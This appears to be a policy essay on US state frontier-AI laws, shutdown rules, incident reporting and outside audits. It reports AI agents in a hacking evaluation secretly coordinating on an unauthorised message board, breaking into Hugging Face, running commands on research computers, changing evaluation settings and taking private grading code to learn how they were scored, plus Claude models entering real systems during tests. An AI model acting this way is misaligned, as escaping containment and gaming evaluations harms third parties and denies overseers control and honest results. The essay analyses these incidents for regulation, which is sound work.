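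State legislators have mostly abandoned the idea of a shutdown requirement. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model fully, along with some modified copies. CSIS notes that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes this requirement. Casper and colleagues propose a milder rule requiring developers to document whether they have shutdown procedures and what these are. A regulator could check what developers report by ordering a drill, much as fire inspectors do.

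### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to learn how the evaluators scored the test. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, five agents built on the others' work to run commands on the company's own research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code.

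Long before the break-in, OpenAI had published a safety framework that named cyberattacks as one of its three priority risks, but this did not prevent the break-in. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities would not have prevented it either, because it happened during such a test. A law that requires these tests without requiring developers to contain them properly may add a little risk.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into other people's real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the connection was live.

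These incidents also show a weakness of reporting deadlines. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. A fourth incident dated from January, but the company found it only in August, while assembling material for an outside inspection by METR. The first search had missed the transcripts that contained it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. A 15-day deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have helped anyone find the January incident sooner.

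SB 53 also might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law mostly requires reports of incidents that kill or injure someone or that realise a catastrophic risk. The closest other category is a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the attack qualifies. The EU code fits better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it may not cover a model that a company is still testing and has not put on the European market. New York's law was not yet in force.

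One duty in SB 53 addresses the danger before anything goes wrong. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. Most other proposals apply when a model is released. Even the clause that New York dropped, which would have barred releasing models that are too risky, would not have applied to agents that had never left the laboratory. But companies write the SB 53 summaries themselves, and a summary could have described isolation that looked sound on paper.

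The duty most likely to have made a difference was outside inspection of how OpenAI isolates and monitors its agents, which no state required of the company at the time. Inspectors could have tried to pass messages between supposedly separate agents to see whether anyone noticed. They might still have missed the message board, but an audit of only the model's abilities would have had little chance of finding it.

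California sued OpenAI on 16 November without waiting for a new law, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegation. Lawsuits like this can cover conduct that lawmakers did not anticipate and force a company to hand over internal records. But they come after the damage, and a fine deters a company only if it expects to survive the accident.

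### Weak rules as a first step

Supporters of the current laws can accept most of these criticisms and still defend the laws as a first step. Published frameworks give critics a specific text to criticise. Incident reports and whistleblower protections make it more likely that people will hear about alarming behaviour before it causes harm. Agencies learn who is building what and hire people who understand the technology. Legislators who later want a stronger law can then draw on those staff and the evidence already collected.

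Casper and colleagues make this argument most carefully. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Poor evidence about a risk can be a good reason to delay a ban, which may turn out to be a harmful mistake, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting rule quickly, because the rule is a light burden and produces the missing evidence. They list 15 such rules, from model registration to independent risk assessments.

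They also argue that requiring records would change companies' incentives. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent may one day read the document aloud in court. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. If the law makes every developer keep records, staying silent is no longer the safe choice, and a court can compare one company's precautions with another's. Such records would matter in cases like California's suit against OpenAI.

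Companies object that paperwork is a burden and will lead to harsher rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding items on the list. They also think legislatures ought to adopt harsher rules when new evidence persuades them to.

The argument depends on people acting on what they learn, and the evidence for that is mixed. Denmark's weak climate act of 2014 set up a council that helped shape a much stronger law. In the American experiments, however, people who had considered a small climate policy were less willing to back a carbon tax. Research on the *foot-in-the-door* effect, in which someone who agrees to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a large one, is not much help. Beaman and colleagues pooled 15 years of studies in 1983 and found that the effect was weak and sometimes reversed.

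The frontier laws give some evidence against the stepping-stone view. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". After California settled on disclosure, New York and the sponsors of a Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards the same narrow template, and New York gave up stronger provisions. Illinois departed from the template by requiring outside evaluation. At most, these cases show that a weak law may limit how strict other states' laws become, as well as setting a minimum for them.

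Weak laws also take up campaigners' time, although a group that spends an afternoon endorsing SB 53 loses very little. The harm is greater when a weak bill competes with a strong one for the same committee's attention, or when legislators can respond to the next concern by pointing to the law they have already passed. Newsom used this argument against the stronger bill, SB 1047, which he vetoed partly because rules for only the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security".

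A federal law could prevent states from going beyond their first AI rules for a while. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which builds on the same core duties as the state laws, adds independent verification organisations, and would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. This might be a good exchange if the verifiers got real access. If they didn't, Illinois would lose its audits and no state could try anything stronger during that time.
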